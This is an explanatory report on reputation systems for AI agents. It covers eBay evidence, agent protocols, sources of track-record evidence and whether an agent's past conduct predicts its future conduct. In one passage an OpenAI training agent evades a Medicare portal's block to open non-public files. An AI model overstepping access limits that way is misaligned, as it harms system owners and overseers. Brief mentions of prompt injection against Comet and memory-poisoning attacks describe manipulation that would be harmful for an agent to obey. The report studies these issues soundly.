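# Reputation systems for AI agents: the available evidence and the missing infrastructure

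## What is a reputation system, and what would AI agents need from one?

A reputation system collects evidence of how people, firms or machines have behaved, turns it into a signal such as a score, and gives that signal to strangers who must decide whom to trust. Online marketplaces such as eBay have run such systems for more than twenty-five years. Researchers and companies now propose them for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal over several steps on behalf of a person, a firm or another agent.

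Suppose a small importer's purchasing agent must find another agent to pay forty foreign suppliers over the coming month. Two agents offer the service at about the same fee. Both descriptions promise expertise in cross-border payments, and neither agent has dealt with the importer before. One of them may pay late, pay the wrong account, or send the money to an account controlled by the agent's owner. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) starts from much the same problem and lists what a buyer might look for: a history of successful transactions, endorsements from other users, verification of the model and its set-up, or a certificate from a recognised authority.

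Payments make the choice harder because they are hard to reverse. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that irreversible tasks, such as a financial trade, need stricter safeguards than reversible ones, such as drafting an email. They also list an agent's options for getting a task done: do it itself, use a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, turn to an outside agent it already trusts, or try a new one. A reputation system matters mostly when the agent is considering a new one.

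### Reputation, identity, authorisation, certification and trust

The importer could learn several things about a candidate that are easy to confuse. Identity is which agent it is dealing with, established in practice by a name, web address, cryptographic key or token to which a record can attach. Authorisation is what the agent may do, for instance make payments of up to $5,000 from one account. Certification is a statement by someone who examined the agent on a particular date against a list of requirements. An agent can have all of these even if it lost money for its last three customers.

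To find that out, the importer needs the agent's track record, the stored evidence of what the agent did and what resulted. A reputation is a signal derived from a track record and available to parties who took no part in the events. A bank's private notes on a payments agent are therefore only a track record until outsiders can consult them or a score based on them.

Trust is the importer's own decision to rely on an agent for a given task at a given risk. Hoffman and colleagues' survey of reputation systems likewise distinguishes reputation, the opinion of the public, from trust, one party's confidence in another for a particular purpose. The same reputation might justify trusting an agent with a $50 payment but not a $50,000 one. The aim is to match the trust placed in an agent to its real capability, which Tomašev and colleagues call "trust calibration".

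### The two jobs of reputation

*Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000) explains that people who deal with each other for years build trust in two ways. Past dealings inform each side about the other's abilities and dispositions. The prospect of future dealings gives each side a reason to behave well, an effect the political scientist Robert Axelrod called the "shadow of the future". Strangers have neither, so a reputation system tries to supply both by making one customer's experience available to the next.

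A reputation system helps keep good providers in the market by informing buyers about quality. If the importer cannot tell a careful payments agent from a careless one, it will pay only what an average agent is worth. Careful operators, who spend money on checking account details, then earn too little and leave, so the average gets worse and the price falls again. Resnick and colleagues take this idea from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons".

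A reputation system disciplines providers by putting their future income at risk. Suppose a payments agent's owner earns a fee *f* on each honest job but could steal an amount *G* once, after which nobody would hire the agent again. Let δ be the value today of a dollar earned on the next job. Honesty is at least as profitable as theft when *f*/(1 − δ) is at least *G*. With a $2 fee and $50 to steal, δ must be at least 0.96, so the owner has to expect many more jobs and care about the income from them. Anything that reduces the number of future jobs, or lets the owner escape a bad record, weakens the discipline.

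### What eBay shows

eBay is the best-known human example. In the period that researchers studied most closely, a buyer and seller who had completed an auction could each rate the other +1, 0 or −1. eBay displayed beside every listing the seller's net score, the number of distinct users who had given positive ratings minus the number who had given negative ones.

Many studies found that sellers with higher scores got higher prices. That alone proves little, since experienced sellers may also write better descriptions, answer questions faster and stock better goods. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports a field experiment that removed most of these explanations. Co-author John Swanson, a postcard dealer with a net score above 2,000, opened seven new seller accounts. He prepared matched pairs of postcard lots and randomly chose which lot of each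 pair to sell under his established name and which under a new one. Service, payment terms and listing information stayed the same. He put the two lots of each pair on sale in different weeks so that buyers would not notice the match.

Across 198 pairs, the dealer sold 63% of the lots under his established name and 56% under the new names. Taking unsold lots into account, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1% more, or about $1.23 on a typical lot of $14.99. The estimate is not very firm. It passes a one-sided significance test (p = 0.044), but its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. The researchers also could not rule out that previous customers caused some of the gap. Buyers who had already rated the dealer accounted for 24% of the bidder–lot combinations under his own name and 11% under the new ones.

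In a smaller experiment, the researchers planted one or two negative ratings on three of the new accounts and compared these with clean new accounts over 35 further pairs. They found no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. Yet in earlier eBay data that the paper cites, sellers with one previous neutral or negative rating had problems in 2.50% of sales, against 0.71% for sellers with a short and spotless history. The researchers suspect that most buyers looked at the net score on the listing and never clicked through to the complaints. A purchasing agent could read a whole profile in a moment, so this weakness may matter less among agents if they are programmed to check.

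Unlike the experiment, which measured how buyers use a reputation, Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) offers evidence on whether reputation disciplines sellers. It compared eBay sellers' ratings before and after a 2008 change that affected the market's transparency. Sellers who had poorer ratings than others before the change tended to earn better ones afterwards, though they still trailed the others. One would expect this if some careless sellers took more care once a bad record became easier to see.

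### What a record of an agent attaches to

Swanson gave the same service under eight names, but an AI agent's service can just as easily change while its name stays the same.

An agent is best described as a configuration run by an operator under an identifier. The configuration is the model, instructions, tools, memory and control code that determine how the agent behaves. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and can change any of these parts. Hu and colleagues point out that a change to the model, tools or instructions can change the agent's behaviour while its name stays the same. One name may also cover several agents, with a coordinating agent passing work to others that run on different models. Many products with different names share a model, since most of the agents in a 2025 index that Hu and colleagues cite rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families.

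When the importer reads that a payments agent completed 400 jobs without a dispute, it has to ask which configuration of the agent completed them. If the operator changed the model last week, that record is still good evidence about the operator but weaker evidence about the agent's current configuration. Hu and colleagues go much further and argue that agents lack the stable identity that reputation depends on.

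### The infrastructure that already exists

Several technical standards already let agents find, instruct and pay one another. None of the standards described here is a reputation system, but each could supply part of one.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, gives agents from different makers a common way to hand tasks to each other. An agent's publisher describes it in an Agent Card, a small file at a fixed web address that lists the agent's name, skills, contact point and login method. The client sees this card and the progress of its task, but not the other agent's tools, memory or model (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*).

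The skills on a card are the publisher's own claims. Google Cloud's documentation defines a skill as something the agent is "highly likely to succeed at", and the shortened card in its *AgentCard* has fields for name, description, interfaces, version and skills, but none for past results. A publisher can also sign a card, and both of the importer's candidates could have valid signatures. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide from the software vendor API7, a signature helps a client verify that nobody has altered the card and that it came from a recognised signer, but the client still needs a policy on which signers to accept.

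The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to a tool or data source, such as a bank's payment interface. Ghumare notes that one agent will often use both MCP and A2A. It would accept the importer's job over A2A and carry it out over MCP, where the importer's agent cannot see what happens.

x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for something on the web in the course of requesting it. The server answers the request with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", as Circle describes. The client then returns a signed payment, and an intermediary checks and settles it, usually, according to API Evangelist's *x402*, in stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency). Coinbase released x402 in 2025, and in July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) launched a body with 40 members to govern it. An x402 receipt can help to prove that a reviewer really paid an agent. It cannot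 prove that the agent did the job well.

A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Anyone can read it or, for a fee, add to it, and no single platform can quietly delete an entry. This makes blockchains attractive for shared records, although false entries persist along with true ones. ERC-8004, an open registry for feedback on agents, has run on public blockchains since January 2026.

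A signed credential is a statement about an agent that a third party can check without asking the issuer. For example, a payments platform might sign a statement that an agent completed 400 payments there without a dispute, and the agent's operator could then show it elsewhere. A third party can verify who made the statement and that nobody changed it, but must still decide whether to believe the issuer.

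### False names and fresh names

All of this assumes that names mean something, and two kinds of abuse exploit the fact that they are cheap.

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many false identities to manufacture or destroy a reputation. The eBay researchers carried out a harmless version, using fictitious accounts to buy lots from their own new sellers and leave negative ratings saying the goods were not as described. One seller received two complaints within a minute of each other, both from accounts with no history, and Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that buyers may have been suspicious. An operator who wanted to ruin a rival payments agent could do the same with thousands of accounts and less suspicious timing.

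Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. If a payments agent steals from the importer and gets a bad review, its operator can register the same configuration under another name that afternoon. If a new name costs *k* and newcomers earn the normal fee at once, honesty now pays only when *f* is at least *G* − δ*k*. When names are free, the fee must be at least as large as the amount the agent could steal, however patient the operator is. With the $2 fee, $50 to steal and δ at 0.98, a new name would have to cost about $49 for honesty to pay.

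That cost need not be a registration charge. Resnick and colleagues wrote in 2000 that newcomers should face distrust until they have either paid an entry fee or accepted worse prices or more risk while they build a record. The alternative is to stop people from acquiring several names. An entry fee or worse terms would also burden an honest new payments agent.

### Four tests

In the same essay Resnick and colleagues named three requirements for a reputation system: entities that last long enough for people to expect future dealings, feedback that the system captures and distributes, and people who use the feedback to decide whom to trust. Agents may work across many platforms, so the question of whether feedback travels needs a place of its own. That gives four tests for any system that claims to provide agent reputation:

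1. **Record:** does it record what agents did and how it turned out?
2. **Signal:** does it compute from that record a signal that a stranger can use?
3. **Transport:** does it carry the signal to another platform, in a form that parties there can check?
4. **Reliance:** do parties on the other platform rely on the signal when they choose an agent?

eBay passed the record and signal tests long ago, and the postcard experiment suggests that its own buyers relied on the result. Transport went worse. Amazon at first let sellers import their eBay ratings, but eBay objected that the ratings were its property, and Amazon withdrew the service.

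## What evidence of agents' past conduct exists, and who holds it?

An importer that wants to check a payments agent's record has to look in several places, because the company that runs the agent, the agent's customers, the websites it has visited and anyone who has tested it each hold some of the record.

Even good evidence may not be about the specific deployed agent that the importer might hire. Some tests cover only the underlying model, and others cover a product, such as ChatGPT Agent, that many customers use for different jobs.

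### Execution logs

An execution log records each step an agent took on a job. For a payments agent, it would list each invoice the agent opened, each account number it looked up and each payment it sent. Logs are the fullest evidence of conduct, and each one covers a single deployed agent. The agent's operator or the platform it runs on normally holds the log.

Users often see part of the log. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents and found that 10 display detailed traces of their actions and the model's reasoning. Another 6 display a summary of the reasoning without the details of tool use. For many business agents, it was unclear from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs.

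A stranger thinking of hiring the same agent sees none of this. The operator could send its logs, but the stranger would have trouble telling whether the operator had left out the bad runs. Platforms also have commercial reasons to keep such data to themselves, as eBay's objection to Amazon suggests.

Sometimes no single party holds the whole record. HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses build their own agents from templates. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot cannot anticipate every use of these agents, while the businesses cannot inspect the underlying model. Working out why such an agent failed might therefore require evidence from both companies.

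The websites that an agent visits also keep logs, which could in principle provide a check on the operator's account. But a website has to know which agent it is dealing with. Only 7 of the 30 agents publish stable technical details that a site could use to recognise them, and 6 present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a site confirm that they came from that product.

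### Incident disclosures

When an agent does something wrong on someone else's system, the best evidence may be in the logs of the agent's developer. The victim then depends on the developer to find and share it. A breach of an Australian government website in 2026 shows how long this can take.

OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. One agent tried to get non-public data from a health research agency and failed. It then tried the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for figures on Australia's public health insurance. The portal blocked its request, but the agent got around the restriction and opened non-public files.

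Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent got in at around 4 or 5am on 19 June, Australian eastern time. It was still 18 June in the United States, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as the 18th, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

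The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and Albanese announced it on 23 September.

The evidence took 83 days to reach the victim and 96 days to reach the public. OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the breach, even though it was in the company's own records, and another 29 days to send the email. The Australian government caused some of the later delay. A reputation system that relied on public reports would have shown nothing wrong throughout the summer.

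It is also unclear whose reputation the breach should damage. Information Age describes the agent as internal and without the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models. The incident is good evidence about OpenAI's controls on its training runs, and some evidence about what its models will do when a website denies them access. It is weaker evidence about any agent the importer could hire.

Outsiders could not check everything either. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability, but the first assurance that the agent had opened no patient records came from OpenAI's own review. A forensic investigation followed.

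Outside researchers produce some incident reports without the developer's help. In 2025, security researchers found that a malicious web page could slip commands to Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. Such a finding describes a product, and other researchers can try to reproduce it. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for 8 of the 30 agents they studied. The other 22 may have had no problems, or they may have had problems that nobody reported.

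### Benchmarks and third-party tests

Test results make it easier to compare agents than incident reports do, because a tester can give every agent the same tasks under the same conditions. But test results don't show how an agent treated its customers.

Developers hold most of the results and choose which to publish. The AI Agent Index is the best source on what they publish. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 items of information on each of the 30 agents, as of 31 December 2025. They found agent-specific system cards for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a system and what risks it found. One case study in the paper counts only two such cards, but the paper's main findings and the Index website both give four. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. The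 researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents and could document it for only three. Nine agents had published results on capability benchmarks.

These numbers measure what developers have published. The researchers used only public information and correspondence with developers, and they ran no tests of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Some developers have probably run tests that they never published, but the importer cannot use those results.

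Published evaluations would not be enough on their own. Staufer and colleagues found that few evaluations test the whole agent instead of the model inside it, although much of the risk comes from the agent's planning, tools and memory. A payments agent built on a well-tested model might still have a badly written tool that mixes up two suppliers' account numbers. The Index also covers only general-purpose agents that are popular or come from major developers, so a small specialist payments agent would not qualify. Its operator is also unlikely to publish more than Google does.

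Outsiders can check a result only if the developer publishes enough detail about the test. HubSpot reports that the security firm PacketLabs ran penetration tests on Breeze, but discloses neither the method nor the results. If a developer names a public benchmark and the version of the agent it tested, others can rerun the test, at least until the developer changes the agent.

### Payments

Banks and card companies keep ordinary payment records private, but payments over x402 usually leave a public trace because they settle on a blockchain. Counting an agent's paying customers from these traces requires matching the payments to the agent. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to match x402 payments to agents in the ERC-8004 registry and usually could not do so reliably.

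A typical x402 settlement on a blockchain records the paying and receiving addresses, the amount, and a unique number that prevents anyone from using the same authorisation twice. It does not record the job or the agent's name. It also does not identify the payment as an x402 payment, since other authorised transfers of the same digital currency look identical.

An investigator therefore has to infer which agent was paid from the receiving address, or wallet. Agents in the registry list a wallet for payments, but several can list the same one. If an operator's payments, translation and travel agents share a wallet, a $30 payment into it could be for any of the three. An operator can also change an agent's wallet, so the investigator must know which agents listed the receiving wallet when the payment was made. Xiong and colleagues credited a payment to an agent only if exactly one agent listed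 the wallet at the time, and discarded all other payments.

Some payments never go to the agent's declared wallet. Under the Agent Commerce Protocol, clients pay into a shared escrow, a program that holds the money until the job is over and then pays the provider. On Base, one of the blockchains in the study, 669 feedback records cited an x402 payment, and 668 of those payments went to the same escrow address. The deposits don't include a job number, and the escrow can pay the provider at an address different from the wallet in the registry. In this dataset, no payout address matched a registered wallet.

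Even if the investigator finds a payment that belongs to one agent, it would not show that the work was good, because in a direct x402 payment the client pays before seeing any result. If the importer's agent pays a fee this way and the payments agent then sends the suppliers' money to the wrong accounts, the blockchain will record the fee but not the mistake. Repeated payments from the same client are better evidence, although an operator could fake them by paying itself from a second wallet.

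Escrow payments are more informative about a job's result. The escrow releases the money if the job succeeds and refunds it if the job fails or expires, so a release suggests that the work passed some check. That check may be slight, because the protocol makes an independent evaluator optional. Escrow payments are also the hardest to connect with a registered agent.

### Client ratings

A rating records what a customer claims to think of an agent's work. Marketplaces hold their own users' ratings, while ratings in the ERC-8004 registry are public. An outsider can confirm from the registry that a certain address gave an agent a score of 90 on a certain day, but usually cannot confirm that the reviewer ever hired the agent. The work happens off the blockchain, and Xiong and colleagues found that at least 98.7% of ratings on each of three blockchains included neither proof of payment nor a link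 to a task.

Ratings in the registry attach to the token that identifies an agent. The owner can transfer this token to someone else, who then displays ratings that a different operator earned.

### Pull requests by coding agents

Coding agents leave an unusually open record in their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that its maintainers can merge (accept) or close. If the project is public on the code-hosting site GitHub, anyone can read the change, the discussion and the decision, and can often run the code.

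AIDev is a public collection of agents' pull requests. The paper *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) described 932,791 of them from five agents. A later version of the collection contains 2.7 million and appears to be the largest dataset of its kind. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports acceptance rates for a curated part of it, which covers 71,677 pull requests that six agents made to 6,673 projects between December 2024 and October 2025.

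| Coding agent | Pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 35,521 | 82.9% |
| Claude Code | 1,942 | 65.4% |
| Google Jules | 487 | 58.1% |
| Devin | 6,172 | 55.1% |
| Cursor | 4,059 | 52.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 23,496 | 50.8% |
| All six | 71,677 | 67.6% |

These rates count requests that were still open as not merged, so they may be slightly too low. There are several reasons to hesitate before using them as reputation scores and choosing Codex on that basis.

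The ranking depends on the sample and the method. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) used a statistical model on a different set of pull requests to estimate each agent's chance of acceptance, and it puts Claude first at 84.3% and Codex second at 73.5%. Agents also do different kinds of work, which affects their acceptance rates. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that maintainers accept changes to documentation more often than new features or bug fixes, so an agent that mostly edits documentation will look better than one that mostly fixes bugs. The mix of tasks does not fully explain Codex's lead, because Codex had the highest acceptance rate for most types of task in that study.

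Pooling different agents' records can reverse a conclusion. Some pull requests include a line that credits a co-author. Yu and colleagues found that maintainers merged 55.6% of requests with this line and 77.5% of those without it. The gap arises because Codex accounts for half the data, has a high acceptance rate and almost never includes the line. Without Codex, the merge rate is 23.7 percentage points higher for requests that include the line.

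Acceptance also depends on who reviews the change. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 changes that agents wrote to make software run faster. Projects that had merged few of their earlier pull requests from other agents accepted 33% of these changes, compared with 84% for projects that had merged many. Some maintainers may have had better experiences with agents, and others may accept most of what they receive. In either case, an agent's acceptance rate depends partly on which projects people use it for.

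A rejected pull request is often poor evidence of how well the agent performed. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that the most common pattern among unmerged requests was closure after little or no attention from reviewers. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that only 35.7% of rejected requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. It also cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review, which is a reason to doubt acceptances as evidence too.

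Qi and colleagues tested that doubt. In one of their examples, Devin proposed a change to the scheduling software Cal.com and claimed it would cut a calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer approved the change and another merged it, 1.1 hours after Devin proposed it. Nobody in the discussion reported repeating the measurement. The researchers then ran 30 other merged changes themselves. Eighteen met their standard for delivering what the agent had claimed, 3 delivered less, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed what the software did in cases that its tests did not cover.

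Acceptance is still some evidence that a change delivers the claimed improvement. The researchers managed to run 23 rejected changes, and only 6 delivered it, a much smaller share than among the merged ones. The comparison is rough because they chose the two groups by different criteria and describe the test of the rejected changes as a pilot.

Finally, these records describe products rather than individual agents. Claude Code's 65.4% is an average over 680 projects, whose users gave it different instructions and often helped with the work. Qi and colleagues cite a study in which maintainers merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, but a person had first revised nearly half of those merged. Someone hiring a particular agent built on Claude Code would need that agent's own pull requests, which are easy to find only if it works under its own name.

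The table below compares the six kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Can an outsider check it? | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution logs | The operator or platform; users see part, and websites log their own side | Rarely | One deployed agent |
| Incident disclosures | The developer or the victim, until one of them publishes; sometimes outside researchers | In part, often months later | A product, or an internal system that nobody can hire |
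| Benchmark and third-party tests | The developer or tester | Only if the method and the tested version are available | Usually a model, sometimes a product |
| Payments | Banks and card companies; for x402, usually a public blockchain | On a blockchain, the transfer yes, but often not which agent earned it, and not the quality of the work | A wallet, which several agents may share |
| Client ratings | The marketplace, or a public registry | In a public registry, the score yes, but seldom whether the reviewer hired the agent | An identifier, whose owner and configuration may change |
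| Pull requests | Public on GitHub for open projects | Yes, including the code, though few people run it | Usually a product across many users and projects |

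## Does an agent's past conduct predict its future conduct?

Even with a complete and honest record of a payments agent's last 900 jobs, the importer would still have to decide whether that record predicts how the agent will handle job 901. Hu and colleagues make the strongest case that it does not, arguing that reputation cannot work for agents built on language models, however good the records are, because these agents lack the stable identity that reputation requires.

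### The case against agent reputation

Hu and colleagues treat reputation as a loop in which a community rewards or punishes someone's conduct, and both that person and any onlookers then behave better. They list eight preconditions for this loop, drawn from biology, game theory, economics and earlier research on software agents, and argue that four features of language-model agents break all eight.

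| Precondition | What it requires | Features said to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The party that earned the ratings is still the one being rated | Replaceable parts, easy copying |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive to get | Replaceable parts, easy copying |
| Behavioural continuity | Past behaviour predicts future behaviour | Changeable persona, replaceable parts |
| Iteration | The same parties deal with each other repeatedly | Changeable persona, replaceable parts |
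| Observability | Others can see the behaviour or get reliable reports of it | Changeable persona, replaceable parts |
| Memory | Both the rated party and the community remember what happened | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Sanction sensitivity | A bad reputation hurts | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Social learning | Others learn from seeing someone punished | Detachable memory, easy copying |

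The components of an agent's configuration can be replaced. Its persona can change because its character comes from training and written instructions, so new instructions can produce a new character. Hu and colleagues cite one study in which giving a model a different persona made its output up to six times as toxic. They cite another in which therapy-style and philosophical conversations made a model drift from its trained character about seven times as fast.

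An agent's memory is detachable because the model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change while the agent works. Anything it remembers about a job is kept in a separate store, which the operator can wipe and an attacker can corrupt. In one attack that the paper cites, attempts to plant false memories through ordinary queries succeeded 98.2% of the time. Finally, an operator can run thousands of identical copies of an agent, delete one with a bad reputation, and start another within seconds.

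Replaceable parts and a changeable persona threaten prediction more than detachable memory and easy copying do, which mainly weaken reputation's power to discipline an agent. Customers rate an agent's identifier, which can stay the same when the configuration doing the work changes. Hu and colleagues compare agent identifiers to aircraft tail numbers. A tail number works because an airframe is physically stable, and anyone who modifies it has to get it recertified. An agent's operator can change its configuration without telling anyone, and the agent keeps its old ratings.

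The paper describes three ways to launder a record through this gap:

- **Silent replacement of parts.** The operator keeps the name and changes what runs behind it, for instance by moving a well-rated payments agent to a cheaper model. This can also happen without any dishonesty when the model's provider updates it.
- **A fresh start.** The operator drops a name with a bad record and registers the agent again, which is whitewashing.
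- **A modified copy.** Someone imitates a respected agent by querying it many times and training a replica on the answers, then alters the replica. Customers may trust it because it resembles the original.

The modified copy is the least serious of these for a reputation system, because it does not inherit any ratings. It benefits from the original's ratings only if a customer mistakes it for the original.

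### A record that hides a change

An agent's record can become misleading when its operator silently replaces the underlying model. Suppose a payments agent succeeds in 882 of its first 900 jobs, or 98%. Its operator then replaces the model, and the agent succeeds in 70 of the next 100. Its profile now shows 952 successes in 1,000 jobs, or 95.2%. The importer might reasonably choose it over a rival with a steady 94%, even though the agent now succeeds only 70% of the time.

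The long history also makes the pooled score slow to react. If the agent keeps succeeding 70% of the time, the score does not fall to 90% until 360 jobs after the change.

Someone who knew the date of the change could spot the problem much sooner. An agent with a 98% success rate has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing three or more of ten jobs, whereas an agent with a 70% success rate fails three on average. After all 100 jobs, a 95% confidence interval for the new success rate runs from about 60% to 78%. The record therefore has enough evidence to show the drop, but pooling the two periods hides it.

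How misleading pooled records are in practice depends on how much an agent's results vary under the same conditions and how much they shift when conditions change.

### Consistency from one run to the next

An agent's record would be a poor guide to its future conduct if its results varied widely from one attempt to the next, even without any updates. Researchers test for such variation by giving the same agent the same task several times.

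In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on 165 general tasks that involve web browsing and files (from the GAIA benchmark) and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks (from τ-bench). Where possible, they turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output. They scored an agent's consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36.

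Consistency was low for all the models. Overall reliability, which also covers qualities such as robustness to reworded instructions, improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy climbed. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, a results page from the same project, lists 12 agents with average outcome consistency between 0.52 and 0.72.

These scores describe single tasks, but a reputation averages over many, which makes it much steadier. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 configurations of coding agents ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks, for 60,000 attempts in all. Each configuration's best run solved 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points more of the tasks than its worst. The researchers warn that this variation can hide the small improvements that many papers report. The importer could still tell a 98% agent from a 70% one.

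The same experiment shows how much success depends on the task. An agent built on the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt and 49.1% in all five of its attempts. With a 63.5% chance on every task, it would have solved only about 10% in all five. The agent almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. A weaker agent, built on DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt and 15.5% in all five.

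*AgentLens* (2026) found a similar pattern when it ran one coding agent five times. The agent's overall score barely changed, with a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94, but the agent passed only 15 of the 32 test scenarios in all five runs. It failed one in every run and had mixed results on the other 16. Scores on a single office-software task can vary even more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), an agent running on a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

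An unchanged agent's record therefore predicts its average performance over many similar jobs fairly well, but any single job poorly. The importer needs all forty payments to go right. If each independently has a 98% chance of doing so, the chance that all forty do is only 45%.

A good record also provides limited reassurance about rare disasters. An agent that has done 900 jobs without stealing anything could still steal on as many as about one job in 300, at 95% confidence. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones and that severe violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

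### Changes after an update

A buyer often cannot tell whether a model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a study in which researchers checked 189 endpoints (the addresses through which software calls a hosted model) every hour for more than four months. They looked for shifts in the probabilities that the models assigned to possible outputs, and found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints and none at the other 160. They had no independent list of real changes to compare these with, and they set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so they may have missed smaller changes.

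An agent's instructions, like its model, can change unannounced. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the live instructions for the chatbot Grok.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted the problems that small open models solved before a version update and failed after it. In one problem, two lines of *n* cars drive through each other and the model must write a function that counts the collisions. The older version of Qwen correctly gave *n*², and the newer one gave *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

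One study examined five updates within the same model family. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the older versions solved between 43 and 125 of the problems the study could use, and the newer versions failed between 10 and 17 of these. Each update therefore lost at least 8% and at most 40% of the older version's successes. Newer versions typically do better overall, so an improved average can hide these losses.

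These models answered single questions and did not act as agents. Each version had only one attempt at each problem, so some of the lost successes may have been unreliable before the update. The results still suggest that an old record deserves less weight after an update but remains informative, because the updated versions repeated most of the earlier successes.

Memory can also change behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a small experiment with an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini. The agent's instructions to be careful were replaced with instructions to be decisive, and it was allowed to store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. When the original instructions were restored but the memories were kept, the agent did not return to its original behaviour, according to a second model that scored the answers.

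### Transfer from one kind of job to another

Even if nothing has changed, the agent may have earned its record doing different work from what the importer needs. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives an example from an invented marketplace. One agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, confirmed by automated tests. A newer agent has done 50 debugging jobs at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, and experts checked the audits. A single score would favour the first agent for a security audit, although its debugging record is weak evidence that it can do one. The paper proposes a separate record for each kind of work, with more weight on jobs that were checked thoroughly. It does not measure how well skill at one kind of work transfers to another.

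*Key Findings*, a summary of Princeton's reliability project, concludes that reliability depends heavily on the type of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency score of 0.61 and accuracy of 62.8% on one benchmark, and 0.84 and 79.5% on the other. But the difference may arise because one benchmark is harder. A better test of whether reliability transfers between tasks would be whether the agents that rank higher on one benchmark also rank higher on the other.

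All 500 tasks in the software-repair experiment were of one broad kind, yet the same agent consistently solved some and consistently failed others. Likewise, an agent's record on "payments" might not show that it handles euro transfers well and yen transfers badly.

An agent that earned its record with a customer who writes careful instructions may do worse for one who does not. Rabanser and colleagues rewrote each task's instructions in five ways that kept the meaning but added the typos and abbreviations of a hurried user. The resulting loss of accuracy varied substantially between models.

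### Four ways to repair the record

Hu and colleagues are right that a pooled score under a fixed name can mislead. Their stronger claim, that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to these agents, faces several objections.

The record should attach to the operator, which can compensate customers and make its agents more predictable. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that operators run automatic checks on each model update and reject any update that fails. An operator that did this well would deserve to keep its reputation when it changes models.

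Hu and colleagues answer that responsibility will weaken in stages. Today's services have identifiable operators who can bear the consequences. As agents delegate to other agents, the nearest person may take the blame for conduct they barely controlled, and eventually some agents may have no responsible person at all. This forecast may prove true, but both of the importer's candidates have operators, and the importer could refuse to deal with any agent without one. A more immediate problem with relying on an operator's record is that it covers all the operator's agents, and a company with an excellent translation agent could still run a terrible payments agent.

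Hu and colleagues consider the objection that corporations have reputations without having bodies. They reply that a corporate reputation rests on people who can lose their money, jobs or freedom. The same is true of a company that runs agents, so this reply helps the case for operator records.

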